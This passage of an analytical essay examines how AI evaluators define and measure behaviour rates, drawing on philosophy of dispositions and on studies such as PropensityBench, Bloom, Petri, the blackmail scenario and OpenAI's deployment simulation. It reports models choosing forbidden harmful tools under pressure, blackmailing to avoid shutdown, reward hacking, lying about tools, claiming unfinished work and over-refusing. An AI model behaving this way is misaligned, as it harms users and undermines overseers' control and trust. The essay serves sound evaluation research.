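A suitable proportion can therefore be anything from a fraction of a percent to a large majority. "Most" and "a few" restrict the number of cases, but "suitable" hardly does, and Vetter asks "suitable for what?" The first answer that occurs to her is "for making the claim about the disposition true", which would be circular.

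An evaluator can choose a threshold better when a decision depends on it. A company might refuse to release a model that deletes customers' files in 0.1% of tasks but accept one that flatters them in 0.1% of conversations, because deletion does far more damage. But the threshold then depends on the harm, so calling a model "disposed" to do something no longer indicates how often it does it.

### Comparing infinitely many cases

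The proportion account also has to compare infinite sets, since a glass can fall in infinitely many ways. Counting doesn't work, as the previous section explained. Manley and Wasserman point out that there is sometimes a natural substitute, such as length. On a line that runs from 1 to 100 metres, the stretch between 1 and 2 metres is much shorter than the rest, so it contains in some sense fewer points, and a random point is much less likely to fall within it.

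For dispositions, they suggest two possible substitutes for length. One is the Liouville measure, which physicists use to assign volumes to sets of possible positions and momenta of particles. The other is the objective probability of the cases. Vetter reports in *Dispositions without Conditionals* that they remain doubtful about both. They also argue that everyday talk of dispositions is vague, so that "we would hardly need a single canonical measure".

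That seems right for glasses and concrete blocks, since any sensible measure will rank them the same way. It is less reassuring when a release decision depends on whether a rate is 0.05% or 0.07%. Prompts also have no obvious equivalent of length or physical volume, and the probability that somebody sends a given prompt varies between products.

Vetter would avoid measures by choosing a finite set of cases, as varied as possible, and counting within it. In her example, Ann gets angry whenever someone shouts at her, however slightly, but never otherwise. Betty sometimes gets angry when people shout at her, stare at her or politely ask her to wait, or when she doesn't get the dessert she wanted. Even if they get angry in roughly the same proportion of cases, Vetter considers Betty more irascible, because her anger occurs in a greater variety of circumstances and is harder to avoid.

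This resembles what evaluators do when they build a test from many different scenarios. It also separates how often a behaviour occurs from how widely it is spread across circumstances, which a single rate combines. A model that deceives only when its search tool is broken is like Ann, and a developer may be able to fix the tool or warn users. But someone has to decide which differences count as variety. If an evaluator treats ten kinds of shouting as ten different circumstances, and staring and waiting as one each, Ann may be rated the more irascible of the two. Vetter accepts that several sets of cases may be equally varied, and asks only that they agree where we have firm intuitions. Evaluators often lack firm intuitions about which of two models is more deceptive.

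### Dispositions as possibilities

Vetter proposes that dispositions are closer to possibilities than to conditionals. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "soluble" as capable of being dissolved and "fragile" as liable to break or easily destroyed. Neither definition contains an "if". On this view, a disposition depends only on the response, or "manifestation", and not on any particular stimulus, so a fragile thing is one that can break easily.

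"Easily" could mean that the thing breaks in at least one situation close to normal. Vetter rejects this reading because the block with an Achilles' heel could then count as fragile, since dropping it on its weak corner may be a normal event. She concludes that a fragile thing must break in enough of the possible cases, though for fragility a few are enough. Other words require different proportions, so one observed break has different implications for each.

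| Description | Cases in which the thing breaks | What one observed break shows |
|---|---|---|
| Breakable | At least one | It is breakable |
| Fragile | At least a few | It may or may not be fragile |
| Robust | A small minority at most | It may still be robust |
| Unbreakable | None | It is not unbreakable |

The concrete block is breakable but not fragile. Similarly, a model that deceives a user once can deceive users, whatever the choice of D, but whether it does so easily depends on how it behaves in the other cases. A developer's claim that a model never gives weapons instructions is like a claim that the block is unbreakable, so one odd prompt that elicits such instructions refutes it. A claim that the model is robust against such requests can still be true if the model fails a few times.

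The possible cases must keep the object's internal make-up fixed and vary its surroundings as much as possible. A vase in a padded box is then as fragile as an identical vase on the edge of a table. For a language model, the natural equivalent is to fix the trained network and vary the prompts. Vetter allows exceptions for dispositions that depend partly on surroundings, such as a city's vulnerability to attack, which is affected by defences outside its borders. An evaluator of a finished product could likewise keep its safety filters and standing instructions fixed.

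Manley and Wasserman object that some dispositions clearly involve a stimulus, such as the disposition to sneeze when near flowers. Vetter answers that the stimulus can be part of the manifestation, so that a person with hay fever can easily be made to sneeze by flowers. But an evaluator often wants to know what a model does under a particular condition, and building the condition into the manifestation makes that harder to express. Vetter also distrusts intuitions about the phrase "disposed to". In a database of 425 million words of American English, she found 226 relevant uses of it, none of which ascribed a lasting tendency to an inanimate object in the way philosophers do. This shows that philosophers use the phrase in a technical sense.

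Their other objection is that possibility is too weak a condition for a disposition, because an atom can remain stable in many possible situations without being disposed to remain stable. Vetter replies that stability, like robustness, is the absence of a disposition to change, and therefore requires more than the possibility of remaining stable. Honesty in a model plausibly works the same way. We wouldn't call a model honest just because it tells the truth in a few cases, though a few lies might be enough to call it dishonest.

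### The reference class problem

A single case belongs to many classes, and the behaviour may have a different frequency in each. Eagle (2004), in *Twenty-One Arguments Against Propensity Analyses of Probability*, gives the example of a man who both smokes and swims regularly. His chance of dying depends on whether we treat him as a smoker or as a swimmer. Adding details eventually produces a class that contains only him, which has no useful frequency because he dies only once. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every interpretation of probability faces some version of it. He concludes that conditional probabilities are fundamental, so that there is a chance of death given that someone smokes, but no unconditional chance of death.

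Suppose a nurse asks a model in Spanish for the maximum dose of a sedative. The model might refuse 1% of medical requests, 4% of requests in Spanish and 30% of questions about sedative doses. All three rates apply to the nurse's prompt, and none is obviously the right one.

An evaluator can run the same prompt thousands of times, which has no equivalent for patients. The class that contains only the nurse's prompt therefore has a measurable frequency, which estimates p(x). An evaluator who knows the nurse's exact prompt and the model's settings doesn't need to choose between the broader classes.

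The problem returns when the evaluator tries to predict the response to a prompt that nobody has tested. Eagle describes a similar difficulty for theories that give each individual event its own probability. Such theories avoid choosing a class, but they give no rule for applying what we learn about one event to others. Knowing that p(x) is 2% for the nurse's prompt doesn't determine its value when a patient asks the same question. *The propensity theory* (2007) offers a solution based on a theory of cause and effect. This might help if evaluators knew which features of a prompt cause a refusal, but they would still need to know how common those features are.

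### Propensity as an account of probability

Evaluators sometimes call a model's tendency to misbehave its propensity. In philosophy, Karl Popper used the same word in the 1950s for his theory of what probability is. He imagined a long series of throws of a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, with one or two throws of a fair die mixed in. The frequency of sixes is about 1/4, but the chance of a six on a throw of the fair die is 1/6. Popper concluded that probability belongs to the physical arrangement that produces an outcome, not to a series of outcomes.

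Some of Popper's followers define a propensity as a disposition to produce a certain frequency in the long run. Eagle objects that a fair coin could land heads every time, even in an endless series of tosses, so it need not produce any particular frequency. Other followers treat propensity as the strength of a tendency on a single occasion. Eagle replies that they have not shown why such tendencies should obey the rules of probability. Some of them also hold that every propensity in a deterministic world is 0 or 1, so ordinary coins and dice would have no propensities in between if physics were deterministic. Neither would most language models, because computers usually generate their "random" choices by a fixed calculation from a starting number.

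Another of Eagle's objections applies to behaviour rates. A fair coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads if someone tosses it. The standard formula for this conditional probability divides the probability of a toss that lands heads by the probability of a toss. But the coin doesn't seem to have a propensity to be tossed, since that depends on the people around it. Similarly, a model may have a tendency to deceive when it receives a certain prompt, but it has no tendency to receive that prompt. p(x) is therefore the only part of a behaviour rate that describes the model, since D describes whoever sends the prompts.

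Eagle accepts dispositions in many cases and rejects only the attempt to define probability in terms of them, so his arguments don't show that models lack dispositions. Evaluators can work with p(x) without such a definition, because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and these determine the probability of every complete response. Adding up the probabilities of the responses that the judge counts as deceptive gives p(x).

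### Whether dependence on context rules out a disposition

There can be a fact about whether a model is disposed to deceive even if the proportion of deceptive responses depends on which prompts we count. Similarly, a glass can be fragile even if it breaks in 70% of drops and 0.7% of all situations. The dependence on prompts would rule out such a fact only if a disposition had to have the same degree in every context, which the main accounts of dispositions don't require.

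On Manley and Wasserman's account, the context determines the relevant cases and the required proportion. Whether the glass meets that requirement then depends on the glass. "Tall" works similarly, since a man may be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player without any change in his height. But the account allows which of two models ranks higher to vary with the context, as in the worked example.

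Vetter's account blocks the argument completely for claims about what a model can do, because one case is enough to make such a claim true, whatever its weight. But her account of "fragile" still involves a proportion, so for claims that a model deceives easily, she needs much the same answer as Manley and Wasserman.

Romero and Craver, in *Dispositions*, distinguish two further views, both common in sciences such as psychiatry. On the first view, a disposition is a statistical regularity in specific circumstances, so a model can have one regularity on coding tasks and another in casual conversation without conflict. On the second, a disposition is the underlying property that produces such regularities. That property can stay the same while the proportions vary, as the structure of a glass does. But the behaviours that evaluators call deception need not all come from one property. A model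 that describes a missing image and a model that lies about finishing a coding task may do so for unrelated reasons.

The view closest to the sceptical conclusion is one Vetter attributes to the philosopher Brian Ellis. On this view, only very specific dispositions exist, such as breaking under a blow of exactly 8.35 newtons, and "fragile" is a loose term for a large collection of them. A model would then have no general disposition to deceive, but it would still have a p(x) for each prompt that does not depend on D.

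## How test prompts are written or generated, and how that moves the rate

Evaluators of open-ended behaviour usually produce a set of prompts without writing down a prompt distribution D, so their method determines D implicitly. They may write the prompts by hand, fill in a template, have a language model generate them from a description of the behaviour, or revise a scenario until the behaviour appears. They may also select past failures from real traffic or search for failures with an optimiser. Each method favours different prompts, and seemingly minor choices within a method can change the rate severalfold.

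### Writing prompts by hand

A hand-written test usually gives equal weight to every prompt its writers thought of and kept, much as Apollo Research's plain average did with its 24 environments. Much of D therefore depends on the writers' interests and on the failures they had already heard of.

The same applies if the prompts only start longer conversations. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and Anthropic relied largely on an automated agent that held simulated conversations based on 250 "seed" prompts. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) call this set "fairly arbitrary" and warn that the absolute scores are not meaningful, though they think clear differences between models generally reflect real differences in behaviour. That seems right for large differences that appear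 on most of the seeds, but another set of 250 could reverse smaller ones.

### Filling in templates

A template fixes the structure of a prompt and leaves slots for details, such as the model's job or the type of deadline. If the evaluator uses every combination of details once, each has the same weight, so D depends on how many options each slot has.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to test whether models resort to harmful tools under pressure. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which means a model copying or modifying itself without human oversight. A language model wrote the scenarios to a fixed structure, and a program checked that each one had a solution. Combining every scenario with each of six kinds of pressure gave 5,874 tasks.

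In each task, the model has a safe tool and a harmful one. The instructions state that both achieve the goal and warn the model not to use the harmful one. The safe tool always returns an error, while messages put the model under growing pressure, such as a shortage of time or money. The score measures the model's tendency to choose the harmful tool.

All four models that Sehwag and colleagues highlight chose the harmful tool more often under pressure than without it. The rate rose as the pressure intensified, though faster for some models than for others. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79.0% of the time under pressure, and its rate varied little with the kind of pressure, from 73.9% to 81.8%. The kind of pressure mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, which chose the harmful tool 7.2% of the time when offered more power and 17.3% of the time when short of resources. Claude's overall rate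 therefore depends on the decision to weight the six pressures equally.

The names of the tools had an even larger effect on some models. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocuous names, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, although the tools' functions and the warnings about them stayed the same. One tool, for instance, was renamed from "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode". An evaluator who used the innocuous names would therefore get a rate almost four times as high as one who used the original names.

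All these rates were measured in situations where the safe option has failed and pressure is increasing. Sehwag and colleagues chose such situations because they expected well-trained models to avoid the harmful tool in a neutral setting. Anyone using the 79% to make a forecast would also need to know how often such situations arise in real use.

### Generating prompts from a description

Writing thousands of scenarios takes a long time, so evaluators increasingly use language models to write them. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool from Anthropic that needs little more than a description of the behaviour, such as "delusional sycophancy", in which a model validates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs. The evaluator puts the description and any example conversations into a settings file, and Bloom then works in four stages.

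1. A language model reads the description and the examples, and writes a fuller account of what the behaviour is and how it might arise.
2. A model invents scenarios that could bring out the behaviour. Each one specifies the situation, the simulated user and the standing instructions for the model under test.
3. A model acts out each scenario with the model under test. It plays the user and makes up the results of any tools. The conversation ends when it reaches a maximum length or when the model running it decides that the behaviour has appeared.
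4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour.

Bloom reports the elicitation rate, which is the share of conversations that score at least 7. For their published benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each pairing of model and behaviour.

Bloom's scenarios depend on its settings file and the models it uses, much as the prompts that Jones and colleagues sampled depended on a fixed instruction. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend citing the settings with any Bloom rate. But the same settings don't give every tested model the same prompts, because a prompt includes the earlier turns of a conversation, and Bloom adapts those turns to the model's replies. If one model objects early on and another complies, they soon get different prompts. The rate then describes the tested model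 together with the model prompting it. Bloom can avoid this by sending every model the same single messages, but it then misses behaviour that only develops over several turns.

The rate also depends on the cut-off score, which is usually 7. In one test of a Claude model instructed to be unduly optimistic, 60% of conversations scored from 1 to 3 and 24% scored from 7 to 9. The rate is about 24% with the usual cut-off, but it would be 40% with a cut-off of 4.

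Petri, another Anthropic tool, also has a model hold simulated conversations and a judge score them, but it is meant for exploration. Its "auditor" model can rewind a conversation and try another approach, or write the beginning of the tested model's reply. These features help to find unexpected behaviour, but they make the share of conversations that show it hard to interpret, since the auditor can keep trying. Gupta and colleagues suggest finding a behaviour with Petri and then measuring it with Bloom.

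### Which settings change a generated rate

Test prompts can differ considerably depending on which model writes them. Gupta and colleagues asked four models for questions to test political bias. GPT-5's questions were almost all neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than the others, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly asked for opinions, while the other two mostly asked about policy. Adding two politically charged examples to the settings made the questions more charged on both sides.

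The choice of model that talks to the one being tested also matters. Gupta and colleagues instructed a Claude model to become more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and compared it with the same model without the instructions. The average scores of the two versions differed by only about 1 point out of 10 when GPT-5 held the conversations, but by about 6 points when the other models did. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 might have concluded that the instructions had little effect.

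To see whether such choices affect comparisons, Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by how much each favoured itself when asked to judge neutrally. They used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agreed across settings, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means there is no agreement. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning Bloom's own models did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased in nearly every case, but the order of the others was much less stable.

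Repeating a test with the same settings usually gave similar rates. The small error bars on Bloom's charts reflect this stability, but they don't include the uncertainty about which settings to use. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true rate of most behaviours, so they checked Bloom on ten Claude models, each instructed to behave oddly in a different way. Bloom gave nine of them clearly higher rates than the same models without the instructions. In the tenth case, self-promotion, the model promoted itself about as often without the instructions. The check suggests that Bloom can detect large differences, but it can't establish whether a rate of, say, 30% is correct.

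Testers also choose how many times to run each scenario. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, used Bloom to test whether Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, would encourage self-harm. With the same scenarios and model, the average score was 23.5% of the maximum when they ran each scenario once, and 51.0% when they ran each one eight times and kept only the worst (highest-scoring) conversation.

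### Background material for the auditor

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied the effect of giving Petri's auditor extra material. They tested for reward hacking, which here means that a model uses an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. Some auditors received a real codebase as inspiration. Others received transcripts of the tested model on a related benchmark and the abstract of the paper that introduced the benchmark. The table gives average scores on Petri's scale of 1 to 10, each from about 20 conversations.

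| Auditor | Tested model | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

In the bottom row, the same auditor tests the same model for the same behaviour. Under Bloom's cut-off of 7, an average of 1.3 would mean that at most one of the 20 conversations counted as reward hacking, while an average of 9.1 would mean that at least 15 did.

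The transcripts explain little of this increase. When Slater and colleagues supplied only the abstract, the scores rose nearly as much, so the auditors probably benefited mainly from a clearer idea of what to look for. The increase also disappeared when they described reward hacking in different terms, though the codebase still lowered the scores of three of the four pairs. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may restrict the auditor to less provocative scenarios, or that it may make the scenarios more realistic, which could lead the tested model to behave better. If the second explanation is right, the higher scores without a codebase overstate how much the model would cheat in real work.

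Extra material had no consistent effect on sycophancy, but it could still affect comparisons between models. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek averaged 5.7 for sycophancy and Grok averaged 3.4. With the codebase, Grok scored higher, at 5.0 against 4.1, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Rewording the same request

Besides deciding what happens in a test, evaluators have to choose its wording and format, which matter even when the meaning stays the same. Sclar and colleagues (2023) and Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) showed that a model's accuracy on standard benchmarks can vary widely between equivalent versions of a prompt. In one case, labelling the options of a multiple-choice test with numbers instead of letters reversed the ranking of four models.

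Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid scoring caused much of this variation between prompt wordings. Automatic scoring can mark a correct answer wrong because it isn't in the expected form, and some wordings produce more such answers than others. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings each. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across wordings under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

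But an average can stay stable while individual answers change. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to a sample of questions. For 73% of the questions, all 12 wordings led to the same verdict. For the other 27%, some wordings led to a right answer and others to a wrong one.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for harmful requests. They reworded each of 370 requests in four ways and sent the originals and the rewordings to five models. The table shows how often the models gave useful help with these requests.

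| Model | Original English | Paraphrase | Chinese translation | Mixed English and Chinese | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 7.3% | 13.5% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 4.3% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.3% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 13.8% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 6.8% |

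The average rate over the five models stays between 8% and 13% across versions, and no version is the most dangerous for every model. Some models vary much more. DeepSeek-V3 has the highest rate of the five on the original requests but the second lowest on indirect questions. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may vary less.

Depending on the model, between 5.4% and 13.0% of the requests were safe in the original version but unsafe in at least one other. Chance is an unlikely explanation. Zhou and colleagues sent each original request five times to two of the models at temperature zero, and no safe request became unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate rises from 14.9% to 27.8% if a request counts as a failure when any of its five versions is unsafe. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can try several wordings, and the average over versions to users who ask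 once.

A developer's standing instructions can have a larger effect than the wording of a request. *RefusalBench* (2026) measures how often models refuse questions about biological research. One check ran 36 prompts on five models under four versions of the standing instructions. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. Most of that variation came from a version that explicitly stressed safety restrictions. This may not count as oversensitivity, since a model that refuses more after such an instruction may simply be following it.

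### Revising a scenario until the behaviour appears

Serious misbehaviour is often too rare to show up in the first draft of a test. In *Propensity Inference*, a UK AI Security Institute study of what influences unsanctioned behaviour, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) typically saw no cases in the first versions of their scenarios. Like many other researchers, they revised the scenarios until some cases appeared. This method gives all the weight in D to prompts that the evaluator kept because they produced the misbehaviour.

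The best-known scenarios of this type come from a 2025 Anthropic study by Lynch and colleagues. In one of them, a model working for a fictional company learned from emails that an employee was having an affair, and blackmailed the employee to avoid being shut down. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the scenario, according to the study's supplementary material, ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. They conclude that the result reveals relatively little about how often models would blackmail people in less contrived situations.

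Summerfield and colleagues compare such work with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace filmed the training of a chimpanzee called Nim and found from the videos that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. A researcher who keeps editing a scenario until a model misbehaves may likewise hint at the desired response. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, to separate misbehaviour from confusion about conflicting instructions. For example, a researcher could tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better. If the model wavers over the desserts too, it is less alarming that it wavers over an instruction to shut down.

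Revision also makes it harder to find out why a model misbehaved, a problem Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis. Suppose a researcher revises a scenario that includes a threat of shutdown until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat to see whether it was the cause. The rate will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher selected a version with an unusually high rate, and almost any change is likely to bring the rate closer to the average (regression to the mean).

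A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the threat has no influence, and everything depends on accidents of wording. The model never blackmails anyone on 98% of possible wordings, and does so in half of runs on the other 2%, so the average rate is 1%. After about 50 attempts, the researcher can expect to find a wording with a rate of 50%. Removing the threat then means rewriting several sentences. If this has an even chance of leaving the accidental effect intact and otherwise amounts to drawing a new wording at random, the expected rate is

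0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 1% = 25.5%.

If an edit to a test prompt halves the rate of a behaviour, the drop may suggest that the model was trying to preserve itself. An irrelevant edit, such as changing the company's name, might have had the same effect, so one useful check is to make an irrelevant edit of similar size and see whether the rate falls as much.

Small samples add a separate bias. If 50 versions all have a true rate of 5% and the researcher runs each one ten times, there is a 99% chance that at least one version will show a rate of 20% or more. Running the chosen version again with fresh samples removes this bias but not the accidental effects of wording, because those are real features of the chosen prompt.

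Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions, such as with and without a threat, and looking for revisions that raised the average rate. In the blackmail example, a wording would have to work about equally well with and without the threat, so the control would no longer be at a disadvantage. Choosing models at random also makes comparisons between them fairer, because a scenario revised against a single model is likely to make that model look worse than the others. Järviniemi and colleagues believe these steps protect their conclusions about causes, but accept that their scenarios may still not represent more natural situations.

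### Possibility and frequency

Researchers who build such scenarios can reply that they never meant to estimate a frequency. Summerfield and colleagues themselves quote a study of a model that traded on inside information and then lied about it, which offers its single example only as an "existence proof". Bowman and colleagues want to find the most concerning actions that models might take, and set aside how likely the opportunities for those actions are to arise in the real world. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues' (2026) follow-up to the blackmail study, presents its new examples as case studies.

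This is a good reply to the complaint that the scenarios are unrepresentative, because one case is enough to show that something can happen, as with the breakable block in the previous section. Even a contrived case is worth knowing about if people might later use the model in untested situations.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to worst cases, but they want evidence that the behaviour is repeatable. They compare a single bad response to a tennis player wrongly calling a ball out, which could be cheating or an honest mistake. Running the same prompt many times partly answers this objection by showing whether p(x) is substantial, but it doesn't establish whether the behaviour is labelled correctly. If a scenario amounts to an instruction to blackmail someone, a p(x) of 90% is evidence that the model follows instructions, not that it would blackmail someone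 on its own initiative.

The reply also no longer holds once someone uses the scenario to produce a rate. Gupta and colleagues used a transcript from the blackmail study as the example for Bloom's self-preservation benchmark, and reported the share of the resulting conversations in which each model tried to preserve itself. That share depends partly on how closely the new scenarios resemble the original, which its designers had adjusted to produce blackmail.

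## Rates measured on samples of real use

An evaluator can take prompts from people who already use the model instead of inventing them. The main proposal for a privileged D is the distribution of prompts that the model will receive in use, so that the rate is the average of p(x) over those prompts. Like the patients in a drug trial, these prompts exist whether or not anyone runs a test. The proposal also settles some of the choices in the previous section, such as how to weight six kinds of pressure. But real use differs between products and from week to week, and it depends partly on the model itself.

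### Origins in software testing and psychology

Software engineers faced a similar problem with ordinary programs. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, point out that all but the simplest programs have far more possible inputs than anyone could test, and that a single bit can determine whether a program fails. They recommend testing according to an "operational profile", which lists the inputs a program receives in use and their relative frequencies. If testers choose cases in these proportions, the failure rate in testing estimates the failure rate in use. In a teaching example by Musa (1999), the profile for a telephone system includes answered voice calls for customers without a pager, with a probability of 0.18, and faxes, with a probability of 0.15.

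Musa and Ackerman also describe a stress test at Hewlett-Packard, in which engineers worked the software for a computer terminal much harder than customers would and tried to make it fail. The failure rate in the test was 47,805 times the rate that customers experienced. The engineers then divided the test results for a second, similar terminal by the same factor and forecast 1.41 failures a year per 100 terminals. The observed figure was 1.58. An unrepresentative test can therefore forecast real use if the ratio between the failure rates in testing and in use is stable from one system to the next, but it may not be stable for two language models.

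In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed a related approach, which he called representative design. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes his complaint that psychologists took care over which people they studied but generalised freely from a few laboratory situations to everyday life. For one experiment, Brunswik had a student interrupted at random moments over four weeks and asked to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, which produced 180 situations from her actual life.

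The choice of situations can determine whether an effect appears at all. Hoffrage and Hertwig's *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?* discusses experiments on overconfidence, in which people answer questions such as "Which of these two cities is larger?" and say how sure they are. On questions that researchers had selected, people were on average 66.7% confident and 52.9% correct. On randomly drawn pairs of German cities, they were 70.8% confident and 71.7% correct. A review of 130 data sets found average overconfidence of 9 percentage points for selected questions and 1 point for representative ones. Difficulty didn't explain the difference, though some psychologists had objected that the selected questions were simply harder.

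An evaluator who samples real use at random still has to decide whose use to sample, and that choice can change the measured rate. In a similar case, Austrian students who compared randomly chosen American cities of more than 200,000 inhabitants were underconfident by 1.6 points, while those who compared randomly chosen cities of more than 400,000 were overconfident by 12.1 points. Hoffrage and Hertwig observe that a representative sample of one class is a biased sample of any larger or smaller class, and admit that they have no general rule for choosing between classes.

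### How deployment simulation works

In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published a method they call deployment simulation, which applies this idea to language models. It forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by giving that model conversations people had with an earlier one.

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
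2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated judge, measure how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs, and freeze these rates as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

The first step defines D by a procedure, so nobody has to list the possible prompts or estimate their frequencies. D_old is the distribution of prompts in the old model's conversations, and D_new is the distribution in the new model's conversations. The new model's behaviour rate on D_old is used as a forecast of its rate on D_new.

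The last step is unusual because most tests of open-ended behaviour have no true rate to compare with, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledged for Bloom. But it can't reveal every error, because the same judge grades both sets of replies. If the judge misses half of all lies, the forecast and the measured real rate will both be too low by the same factor and still agree.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, of which eleven concern unsafe content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine mostly concern the model's honesty and conduct, such as lying about tools. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 and compared them with about 700,000 conversations after its release. They made the forecasts for earlier releases in retrospect.

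### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest prediction is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. These tests cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so three releases gave 27 changes to predict. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%).

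Extremism accounts for part of this gap. Every model had a failure rate of zero on the Challenging Prompts for that category, so the test could not predict any change, which explains three of its six misses. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9, although some of those changes were so small that their direction hardly matters. OpenAI's forecast of a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content for GPT-5.6 Sol is one of these smaller changes. The simulation's record on changes of that size is little better than chance, though OpenAI may have improved the method since.

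The forecasts also estimate the rates themselves. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
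| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. The forecast implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

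Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others and remain so from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and about 0.87 for forecasts that reuse GPT-5.2's rates.

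Williams and colleagues formally compared the simulation with this assumption of unchanged rates. They scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures they later counted. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, which means that a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about two thirds of the time if neither method had an advantage. A few categories largely determined the outcome. The simulation's gain on lying about tools roughly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and without calculator hacking the two methods would have scored almost the same.

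The simulation had smaller errors than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Looking only at these categories favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor in all of them. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change this much. Still, the old rates could not have warned about lying about tools, and such warnings are the main reason to make a forecast.

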